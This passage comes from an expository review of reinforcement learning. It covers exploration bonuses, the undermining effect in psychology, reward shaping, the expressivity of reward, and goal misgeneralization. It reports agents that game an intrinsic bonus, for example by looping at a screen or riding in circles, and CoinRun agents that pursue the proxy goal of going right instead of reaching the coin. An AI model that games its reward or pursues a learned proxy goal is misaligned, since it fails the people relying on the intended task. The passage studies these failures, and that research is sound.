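The researchers could also make the active inference agent more random. At a setting where it lived about as long as the occupancy agent and chose its actions about as unpredictably, it made 3.8 trips between the corners per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. More randomness made it roam more widely but die sooner.

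Moreno-Bote helped develop the occupancy principle, and the test suits an agent based on it because such an agent is designed to cover ground. All the uncertainty in this grid world was also at the food sources, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more broadly where there is more to find out. The experiment measured only how widely an agent moved around the grid, which is not the same as how much it learned about the world.

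### The alarm machine

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, propose a way to compare what agents learn. They imagine a machine whose alarm may ring a single time, at a moment the agent cannot know beforehand, or may stay silent forever. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two modes, and it cannot change its mind later:

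- **Inspect.** The machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off.
- **Play.** The machine reveals nothing about the alarm, but the display stays on. At every other step it shows a digit, which the agent controls with two buttons, in a colour that depends on a fair coin toss.

In both modes, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings. The agent also knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from watching the display.

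Inspecting seems to be the better way to explore, and Viteri and colleagues make this precise by testing whether one policy's records can be used to fake another's. Suppose someone has the full record of what an agent did and observed under policy A, and must use it to fake a record that policy B could have produced from the same starting point. They may toss coins and request as long a record from A as they like, but they don't know which possible world is the real one, so their method must work in all of them. If they can match the true probabilities of B's records to any desired accuracy, for records of any fixed length, then A explores at least as well as B. If, in addition, no method can use B's records to fake A's in this way, A strictly dominates B.

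A forger with an inspecting agent's record can fake a playing agent's record by copying the alarm observations, working out the digits from the buttons the playing agent would press, and tossing coins for the colours. But they can't use a playing agent's record to fake an inspecting agent's. If a playing agent has heard nothing for 1,000 steps, its record looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so the forger can do no better than toss a coin to guess what inspection would have revealed, for an error of 1/2. If an agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, and waiting longer never reduces it.

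This error is measured in the worst possible world, which is a demanding standard. In the example, the agent starts with a 1/2 probability that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, the probability that it will still ring is only 1 in 1,025. Averaged over these probabilities, a playing agent eventually learns the answer almost perfectly. The example is therefore an objection to playing only if we require the agent's evidence to be reliable in every world, including those where the alarm rings extremely late. If good average knowledge is enough, one could reasonably say that the playing agent only learned more slowly.

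### Why counts, surprise and empowerment favour the display

Viteri and colleagues asked which mode an agent would choose if it maximised various intrinsic rewards perfectly.

The first test used a count-based bonus of the kind used in Atari games. The machine has only four possible observations, and the bonus for each one shrinks as the agent sees it more often. After inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but the blank display and the silent alarm, which share one label. The active display produces more variety. Over 100 observations, an inspecting agent can earn at most 22, while a playing agent that keeps pressing the right button earns at least 24. For any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus chooses to play.

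A reward for surprise leads to the same choice. The agent knows that the colours are random but cannot predict them. Each colour has a probability of 1/2 and earns −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, however long the agent has watched, whereas a blank display earns nothing. This is the noisy television problem, and it occurs even though the agent's predictions are already as good as possible. The agent plays at every discount rate below 1, so greater patience doesn't help.

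Empowerment rewards the digit but not the coin tosses. While the display is on, the agent's choice of button controls one bit of what it sees, but the agent can't influence the alarm. Playing therefore earns an average of half a bit per step, and inspecting earns nothing. This proof uses the original definition of empowerment, in which the agent imagines fixing its actions in advance and looks only at the last observation, so it doesn't cover versions in which imagined actions respond to events.

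Blaming empowerment for this result is also a little unfair, because Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure control, and the playing agent does have more of it. The alarm machine shows that an agent can gain control without gaining knowledge. This is compatible with Barto's view that intrinsic motivation serves mainly to build skills, although skill at changing a digit has little value.

### Occupancy, state entropy and skill diversity

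Other objectives depend on the states an agent visits, so Viteri and colleagues tested them in separate small worlds. Each world has one hidden bit, which one particular action reveals, but only if the agent takes it first.

In the test for maximum occupancy, the agent can *read* the bit, which takes it to a state that the bit determines, or choose *noise*, which takes it to one of two other states at random. It then stays there with no further choices. With α and β both equal to 1, always reading scores 0 bits, because neither the action nor its result is uncertain. Always choosing noise scores 1 bit. Under the best policy, the agent reads a third of the time and scores 1.58 bits, which leaves a forgery error of 1/3. If β is 0, as in most of the simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, random results no longer add to the score, but the agent then does best by choosing evenly between the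 two actions, so it still misses the bit half the time.

Another family of methods maximises state entropy by spreading an agent's visits as evenly as possible over the available states. Here the agent starts in one state and can end up in either of two others. A *test* sends it to the state that the hidden bit determines, while a *random* move sends it to either with equal probability. With a discount rate of 0.9, always testing gives an entropy of 0.47 bits and always moving at random gives 1.37, so the ideal agent never tests. The even spread exists only across many runs, since the agent visits only one of the two final states in each run.

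*Diversity Is All You Need*, a method by Eysenbach and colleagues, teaches an agent a set of different skills. The agent draws a skill at random at the start of each run. It earns reward if an observer could tell from its state which skill it is using, and also for acting unpredictably within each skill. In the test world, the agent has two skills, and it can read the hidden bit or go to one of two labelled states. If both skills sometimes read the bit, they sometimes end in the same state and the observer cannot tell them apart. In an ideal agent, therefore, at most one skill reads the bit, so the agent discovers it no more than half the time. In one perfect solution, each skill goes to its own labelled state and the agent never reads the bit.

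Each of these worlds has only two possibilities, and an agent that misses the bit never gets more evidence about it. The results therefore don't depend on unlikely late alarms, unlike those for the alarm machine. But Viteri and colleagues built each world to expose a weakness, so we can't rank the objectives by comparing the sizes of errors across worlds. We also can't infer how often such choices arise in practice, where a robot can usually go back and check something it skipped.

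### When a reward for information works

An agent can also receive a reward for changing its beliefs about which world it is in. The colours on the display don't change these beliefs, so the agent gets no reward for observing them. Viteri and colleagues tested four rewards of this kind. With any discount rate below 1, all four led the agent to inspect the alarm machine.

The four rewards differ in how they measure a change of belief, and a second example separates them. The world contains four hidden bits. One action reveals all four at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

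| Reward for a change of belief | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square root of probability) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3.00 |

With expected information gain or Brier rewards, the total reward depends only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. With the other two, it also depends on how the beliefs change in between, so an agent can earn more reward by learning less overall but in several stages. The agent still prefers the three bits at any discount rate of 0.9 or above.

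Viteri and colleagues prove that, for information gain and Brier rewards, a policy that strictly dominates another always has a higher total reward. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, that the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, and that rewards are not discounted. Under the same assumptions, if any policy can learn everything there is to learn from the machine, the policies with the highest reward are exactly the ones that do.

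The guarantee can fail with infinitely many worlds. On the alarm machine without discounting, every policy eventually earns the same 2 bits of information, because a playing agent's uncertainty disappears on average as the silence continues. Discounting breaks this tie between inspecting and playing by making early information worth more. Viteri and colleagues also extend the guarantee to some infinite sets of worlds, under technical conditions that rule out cases like the alarm.

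The guarantee also requires that the agent start with the right list of possible worlds. Schmidhuber's compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of past observations, doesn't need such a list, and this can be a weakness. Suppose one of two buttons reveals a hidden bit and the other shows a coin toss, and the machine repeats the result forever. Without information about which button is which, the compressor can't distinguish the two kinds of record. In one of the two possible wirings, at least one of the best policies under this reward therefore presses the useless coin-toss button.

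Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that directly measures how well an agent's record could stand in for others. It rewards every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but no general method can calculate it for every policy. They tried simpler versions in 22 small problems where agents had three steps to gather evidence. One version, which minimised the average forgery error, had a lower worst-case error on four-step records than the Brier reward in 18 problems and a higher one in two. However, an earlier benchmark in ten problems, which measured how well agents could answer yes-or-no questions about the world, produced five ties and five losses against Brier. For now, the score is therefore more useful as a standard than as a training reward.

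### Ideal maximisers and agents in training

These theorems all concern policies that already maximise their objective. An agent in training doesn't start with such a policy, and its mistakes can be informative. If engineers restart the alarm machine thousands of times with the same alarm setting, an agent that acts partly at random will sometimes inspect it. Its training data will then include the answer, even if the policy it finally learns always plays. The learning algorithms for state entropy also use repeated restarts, whereas Viteri and colleagues judge the finished policy on a single run.

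This helps explain why plain prediction error could do so well in Keller and colleagues' comparison, where a world model learned from everything the agent did while exploring and no random display distracted the agent. On the alarm machine, better training would make matters worse, because an agent would inspect less often as it got closer to the maximum reward for surprise.

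## What happens when external and intrinsic rewards are combined

The agents at the alarm machine received only intrinsic rewards. Most curious agents also have a task, and their designers usually add the external reward for that task to the intrinsic one. Psychologists have studied a similar combination in people since the early 1970s by paying them to do things they already enjoy. Payment sometimes leaves people less interested than they would be without it, which a sum of two positive rewards doesn't predict.

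### Paying people to do what they enjoy

Deci reported three experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 participants solved puzzles by arranging blocks to match pictures in three sessions on different days. In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. Deci then told them that the money had run out, and the third session was unpaid. Partway through the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. The participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do something else, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles.

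Between the first and third sessions of Deci's experiment, the paid group's time on the puzzles fell relative to the unpaid group's. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico acknowledge in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) that the experiment was too small and the effect only marginally significant. When Deci repeated it with praise instead of money, the praised group kept its interest while the control group's declined.

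In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later they put the pens out during free play. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got the certificate as a surprise.

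Deci proposes that people enjoy an activity partly because they feel they chose it. Working for a reward can make them feel controlled by it, and this feeling persists after the reward stops. Praise is less likely to feel controlling, and it makes people feel competent. A child who gets a surprise certificate for drawing is also less likely to feel controlled, because the child wasn't drawing to get it.

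### How strong the evidence is

Psychologists call this the undermining effect. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies of it in a meta-analysis. They measured effects as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the standard deviation. If the time people spend on a puzzle has a standard deviation of 100 seconds, a d of −0.40 means that the rewarded group spends 40 seconds less on it. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, carried out a newer analysis of 142 laboratory experiments. The two analyses agree fairly closely on what people do when they are free to choose:

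| What the reward was for | d, 1999 analysis | d, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the activity | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Completing it | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback, not a tangible reward | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Unexpected rewards had almost no effect in Lehtivuori's analysis (−0.04), as with the surprise certificates.

The effect drew criticism early. *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (Calder, 1975) discussed problems with Deci's methods. A 1994 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce found the effect to be minimal. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) replied that this analysis was seriously flawed. Another analysis that year, by Cameron and colleagues, found that rewards for good performance either increased intrinsic motivation or made no difference.

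Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Lehtivuori found much weaker effects on how interesting people said an activity was, and rewards for doing it well slightly increased their reported interest (d = 0.11). Across 42 samples of people at work, he found no overall link between rewards and intrinsic motivation. Nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, as *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013) points out. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero.

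In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated an experiment on incentives and donations, according to FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*. The replication supports a related effect, but it doesn't directly confirm Deci's result because the experiment didn't test whether people keep doing an enjoyable activity once a reward stops.

Promising people a tangible reward for a simple, enjoyable task probably makes them do less of it afterwards. We have much less reason to expect a salary to make people lose interest in their work.

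### Why adding the rewards gives the wrong prediction

Suppose a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for each puzzle and, ignoring later steps, has learned to value a puzzle at 1. An experimenter then adds a payment of 2 per puzzle. After ten paid puzzles, the agent's estimate is 2.30. When the payment stops, the estimate falls back toward 1, reaching 1.45 after ten more puzzles. It never goes below 1, so the agent should be more willing to do puzzles for a while and then return to normal. Behaviourist psychologists made the same prediction about people.

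Interest can drop even if the external and intrinsic rewards simply add together. If the intrinsic reward fades with practice and payment leads to more practice, the puzzles will become boring sooner. With a novelty bonus of 1/√N after N puzzles, someone who has done 5 gets 0.45 for another, and someone who has done 15 gets 0.26. This could explain some results, but probably not the children's, because those who got a surprise certificate had also spent time drawing and kept their interest.

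Another possibility is that people are disappointed when a reward stops. A study of seven-year-olds, *reward induced decreased play effects*, tested whether children come to dislike an activity because they anticipate this frustration. Capaldi's rats may have shown something similar. After they became less hungry, those trained with a large reward ended up running more slowly than rats that had never been very hungry. An agent could reproduce this if it compared each reward with what it was used to, but an ordinary sum of rewards doesn't include that comparison.

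### Models of the undermining effect

Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, simulated the effect with two learning systems that compete to control behaviour. A goal-directed system plans with a world model and receives an intrinsic reward when that model improves. A habit system stores the value of each action and learns only from external rewards and the costs of acting. The agent plans only when planning is worth the time it takes:

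plan if value of better information > average reward × planning time

For example, suppose better information is worth 0.3 and planning takes 0.5 units of time. An agent with an average reward of 0.2 per unit of time will plan, because it gives up only 0.1 by doing so. If payment raises the average reward to 1, the agent would give up 0.5 by planning, so the habit system takes over. Practice also makes the habit system more certain of its values, which makes planning less useful, so habit may stay in control after payment stops. The habit system then gives the agent no reason to act, because it was never rewarded for learning.

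In one set of simulations, agents that had once received an external reward became less active after it stopped than agents that had never received one. The promise of a larger reward also made the agents worse at a complex task, an effect that experimenters have sometimes seen in people.

This model still maximises reward, but it doesn't combine external and intrinsic rewards into a single sum, because only one system receives the intrinsic reward. That assumption is questionable, since Schmidhuber trained a Q-learning agent, which stores values without planning, on a curiosity reward in 1991. The model also needs another assumption to explain the children's behaviour, because its average reward changes in the same way whether or not an award was promised. This could be that a promise raises the expected average before a child starts to draw.

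Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation* (2025), offer a verbal account rather than a simulation. They argue that the brain processes external and intrinsic rewards in largely the same way, and that learning can sustain itself because knowing more about a subject raises new questions and makes further learning easier. A conspicuous external reward can interrupt this cycle by drawing attention away from the pleasure of learning.

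But an external reward may help someone who hasn't started. A student who expects algebra to be dull won't discover that it is interesting without trying it, and a sticker may be enough to get them to try. An agent that adds its external and intrinsic rewards together can reproduce this, since an external reward can make it try an activity whose intrinsic reward it has underestimated. Bardach and Murayama cite a study in which people who were paid to exercise kept exercising more after the payments ended, but acknowledge that their account has little evidence so far.

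Adding external and intrinsic rewards together describes some human choices well. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) models people as learning from a weighted combination of the points they win and an internal signal for reaching a goal. The model fitted data from 935 participants as well as a leading alternative did, and it did better in a new experiment. So people may add the two rewards in some situations, while in others a promised reward changes how rewarding the activity itself is.

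### How a bonus can change the best policy

Artificial agents have the opposite problem, because an intrinsic reward can make them perform worse on the task. Suppose an agent in a room has two actions. *Finish* earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. *Look* earns no task reward and leaves the agent in the room, but a colourful screen gives it an intrinsic reward each time. The discount rate is 0.95.

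Without the intrinsic reward, the agent should finish immediately. With an intrinsic reward of 0.4, looking forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.95) = 8, so finishing is still better. With 0.6, looking forever is worth 12, and the best policy is never to finish, because the agent can collect the intrinsic reward repeatedly, even though it is small compared with the task reward.

Designers who reward progress toward a goal have run into the same problem. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

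### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are always safe to add. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole sequence of states, the discounted bonuses are:

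[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. The proof requires the potentials to be bounded and the final state of an episode to have a potential of 0.

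In the example, if the room has a potential of 4 and the end of the episode has a potential of 0, each look earns a bonus of 0.95 × 4 − 4 = −0.2, for a discounted total of −4 if the agent looks forever. Finishing earns a bonus of 0 − 4 = −4. Finishing is therefore worth 6 in total, which is still exactly 10 more than looking forever.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends on the state, the action and the next state but doesn't have this form, there is some task in which no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in other tasks, but no general guarantee covers it.

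Most curiosity bonuses aren't potential-based because they depend on the agent's history, such as how often it has visited a room or what its predictor has learned, while a potential depends only on the current state. They also reward the agent for arriving somewhere interesting without penalizing it for leaving. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to zero around any loop, but a curiosity bonus can give the agent a net reward for looping past a colourful screen.

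A designer can restore the guarantee by subtracting all the bonuses the agent has collected, adjusted for discounting, from its reward at the end of each episode. Grant Forbes and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). However, keeping the best policy unchanged isn't always desirable, as the simulated bird that searched for worms showed.

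### Bonuses that fade

A simpler solution is to shrink the bonus with each look. If the screen's reward is 0.6/√N on the Nth look, the first look earns 0.6 and the second 0.42. Each look delays the task reward by one step, which reduces its value by 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. The best plan is therefore to look once and then finish, for a total of 0.6 + 9.5 = 10.1.

Count-based bonuses fade automatically as the agent revisits states, and a designer can make any bonus fade by reducing its weight during training. But if the weight falls too early, the agent may stop exploring before it finds the task reward. Ecoffet and colleagues, working on Atari games, argued that even a bonus that fades only with visits can make an agent abandon a half-explored area.

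### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

The agent can also learn several policies at once. Never Give Up (Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2020), whose novelty reward did well in Keller and colleagues' comparison, trains 32 policies within one network. Each policy gives the novelty reward a different weight, from 0 to 0.3. If the screen has a novelty reward of 2, the policy with a weight of 0.3 receives 0.6 each time it looks and keeps looking, while the policy with a weight of 0 finishes the task.

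All of Never Give Up's policies learn from the same pool of experience, so the policy with no bonus can learn from a reward that a policy with a larger bonus found. At test time, the agent uses only the policy with no bonus. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, where Burda and colleagues' agent had found no positive reward.

Agent57, which the same group published later in 2020, also learns which of these policies to use during training. It tracks how many points each has recently scored and favours the better ones, while still trying the others. It also uses separate networks to estimate the returns from novelty and from the task, which makes learning more stable when the two rewards differ greatly in size. Agent57 was the first system to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

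Separate policies keep the bonus out of the task policy's objective, but they don't make exploration efficient. The exploring policy can still spend its time at the screen, which leaves the task policy with little useful experience to learn from.

### Choosing the weight automatically

Eric Chen, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues (2022) adjust the balance between task and intrinsic rewards automatically in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. They train one policy on the task reward alone and another on both rewards, and require the second to do as well on the task as the first. The algorithm gives the task reward more weight when the second policy falls behind and the intrinsic reward more influence when it is ahead. In the room with the screen, the policy that keeps looking would score 0 on the task against the other policy's 10, so the weight on the task reward would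 rise until finishing the task became the better choice. The method consistently improved results across 61 Atari games without tuning the weight by hand.

Wang and colleagues adjust the intrinsic reward more finely, giving a separate weight to each of several events, such as eating an apple or eating poison. They align it with the task reward by changing these weights to reduce the angle between the directions in which the two rewards push the policy's parameters. If the task reward pushes two parameters by (1, 0) and the intrinsic reward pushes them by (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees. Changing the weights so that the intrinsic reward pushes them by (1, 0.2) reduces the angle to about 11 degrees.

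In one of their tests, the task reward for eating an apple or poison arrived ten steps late. An intrinsic reward for the event itself can arrive immediately, which makes it easier for the agent to learn which action was responsible. But the method needs some task reward to compare with. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that has never scored gets no learning signal from the task, so it can't learn which events to reward. Chen and colleagues' method has a related limit. Two policies that both score zero are equally good at the task, so comparing them can't show whether the agent is exploring usefully.

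## Whether every motive can be written as a reward, and whether trained agents pursue their reward

Adding a task reward to an intrinsic reward assumes that one number can represent both motives. Sutton's reward hypothesis extends this assumption to every goal and purpose, including loyalty to a friend.

Even if a designer can write every goal as a reward, an agent trained on a reward may not pursue that reward. The soda-can robot could earn a perfect score in training and then, in a new building, head for something other than cans.

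### The claim that reward is enough

Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence and imitation. In one example, a squirrel's reward might be how long it survives. To survive, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and avoid predators, so a single reward could lead to many abilities.

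In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximizing a single numerical reward can account for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but not for all of them. Animals and useful machines have several conflicting objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues think an agent should receive a separate reward signal for each. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

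A weighted sum can't represent every trade-off, though. Suppose a driverless taxi has three routes, with scores for safety and speed of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and its passengers want the balanced route. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced route always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced route. A single reward can still represent this preference if it is the lower of the two scores, which gives the balanced route 4 and the others 0.

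A strict priority is harder to represent as a reward. Suppose safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a reward of 11 × safety + speed ranks the routes correctly, because one point of safety outweighs any difference in speed. It fails once the routes involve risk. A 1% chance of losing one point of safety lowers the expected reward by only 0.11, so the taxi would accept it to gain one point of speed. Someone with a strict priority would refuse. With a larger weight on safety, the taxi would still make this trade, but only when the risk is smaller.

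Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that one signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can go unmet for hours or days. This argument is less convincing, because a reward function that depends on the state of the body can penalize pain immediately and hunger only when it is severe. Homeostatic reinforcement learning already combines several bodily deficits into one drive.

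Their argument about learning is better. An agent that receives only the total reward doesn't learn how much each objective contributed, so it has to learn again when its priorities change. An agent that predicts each component separately can reweight its predictions immediately, much as the salt-deficient rats changed their response to the lever before tasting any salt. This is a good reason to give an agent more information than a single number, even if a single number can express its goal.

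### A goal that no simple reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the agent's current step. A version of their example has only two states and two actions.

A robot alternates between a left room and a right room, regardless of which button it presses. In each room it presses a red or blue button. Its designer accepts either color, as long as the robot always presses the same one in both rooms.

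If the robot starts in the left room, and presses x whenever it is there and y whenever it is in the right room, its return is:

V(x, y) = r(left, x) + γ r(right, y) + γ² r(left, x) + γ³ r(right, y) + …

= [r(left, x) + γ r(right, y)] / (1 − γ²)

There are four possible policies. Adding up their returns in pairs gives:

V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = V(red, blue) + V(blue, red)

The two sides are equal because each contains the same four rewards with the same weights. Suppose both consistent policies are optimal, with a return of M. The left side is then 2M, so the returns of the two mixed policies must also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, the highest possible return, so both must equal M. Any reward function that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the mixed policies optimal too.

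The same equation rules out a weaker solution, in which the consistent policies have different returns but both beat the mixed ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, where the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. They find that no reward captures it, even if the discount rate or the way the agent moves between states is changed. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

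Goals that no reward function can capture are fairly common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, typically in worlds with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets with a suitable function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. A goal may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them.

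An engineer who only needs a consistent robot could get one by rewarding red in both rooms. But that reward would express a narrower goal than consistency, because a robot that always presses blue would count as a failure.

### When one number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

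1. **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
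5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice, which guarantee that a single number can measure the value of each whole history. The fifth allows this number to be built up one step at a time:

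value of (t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × value of h

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows, and the discount rate γ(t) can vary from step to step.

The robot with two buttons violates the fifth condition. It should prefer red on the right after pressing red on the left, and blue on the right after pressing blue on the left. The formula can't reverse a preference this way, because an earlier step can only multiply the difference between red and blue by γ(t), which is never negative.

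The taxi's strict priority for safety violates continuity, since no gamble with any risk to safety is good enough. Goals that limit an average can violate independence. Suppose a robot should collect as many cans as possible while using at most 5 units of energy on average. Plan A collects 4 cans with 5 units, and plan B collects 10 cans with 8 units, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss then decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays switched off. Plan A now averages 2 cans and 2.5 units, while plan B averages 5 cans and 4 units. Both are within the limit, so the preference reverses and B is better.

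*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any collection of deterministic policies, including the two consistent ones, some set of several rewards picks it out. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that several rewards can express goals that one can't. Bowling and colleagues reply that these goals break at least one of their conditions, so whether the goals count against the reward hypothesis depends on whether we think a sensible goal has to meet those conditions.

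### What memory rescues, and what is left to rule out

A designer can solve the two-button problem by adding the colour the robot pressed last to the state. The reward is 1 for repeating that colour and 0 otherwise, including on the first press. If γ is 0.9, always pressing red or always pressing blue is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A robot that alternates gets 0, and one that switches even once loses a reward, so only the two consistent policies are optimal.

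This solution works very generally. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history:

reward for a step = value of the history with that step − value of the history before it

As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving only the value of the complete history. Barto's version of reinforcement learning allows such rewards because it counts memories and beliefs as parts of the state. However, they can be impractical. After 20 presses there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of colours, and an agent that treats each one as a separate state will hardly ever see the same state twice.

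This fix also makes the theory easy to satisfy, because anything an agent does is optimal under a reward of 1 for doing exactly that and 0 for anything else. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes a similar complaint about Silver and colleagues' claim, calling it "so vague as to be almost meaningless."

Even with unlimited memory, the formal hypothesis excludes strict priorities, some goals with limits on averages, and values that a person can't compare, such as justice and mercy. But these are restrictions on preferences, and behaviour is poor evidence against them. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate the conditions for rational choice. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goals may be rational even when their behaviour isn't. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that very little observable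 behaviour, in people or animals, could refute the hypothesis.

A reward explains behaviour only if someone specifies it before looking at the behaviour. The hypothesis that the playground robot maximises a reward for learning progress predicts that it will lose interest in a toy it has mastered, which an experiment could disprove. The claim that the robot maximises some unspecified reward can't be tested this way.

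### Reward in training and in use

An agent trained on a reward function that expresses a goal perfectly may still end up with a different goal. In slides on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx describes reward as having to both provide the signals that update a learner and be what the agent is trying to achieve.

In deep reinforcement learning, these two roles can be separate. During training, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights of a neural network, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. An agent that at first jumped half the time when it came to a gap might end up jumping 95% of the time. The reward is usually not one of the network's inputs, so engineers can stop computing it after training and the agent will still jump.

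Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what a trained agent has learned to pursue. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), describes training at this scale as using 100,000 different levels and 200 million steps.

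Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Although the reward function was correct throughout, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

In further tests, the agent's value function gave high values to positions near the end wall, and these values were about the same whether or not a coin was in view. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though its value function gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different goals, and neither was the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024)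 found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

More varied training largely solves the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But the designer has to know which two goals to separate, and a complex task may have many alternative goals that nobody has thought of.

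In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collected keys and was rewarded only for opening chests, which used up one key each. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. It had learned to seek keys, which were only a means to the reward.

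### Turner's argument that agents don't aim at reward

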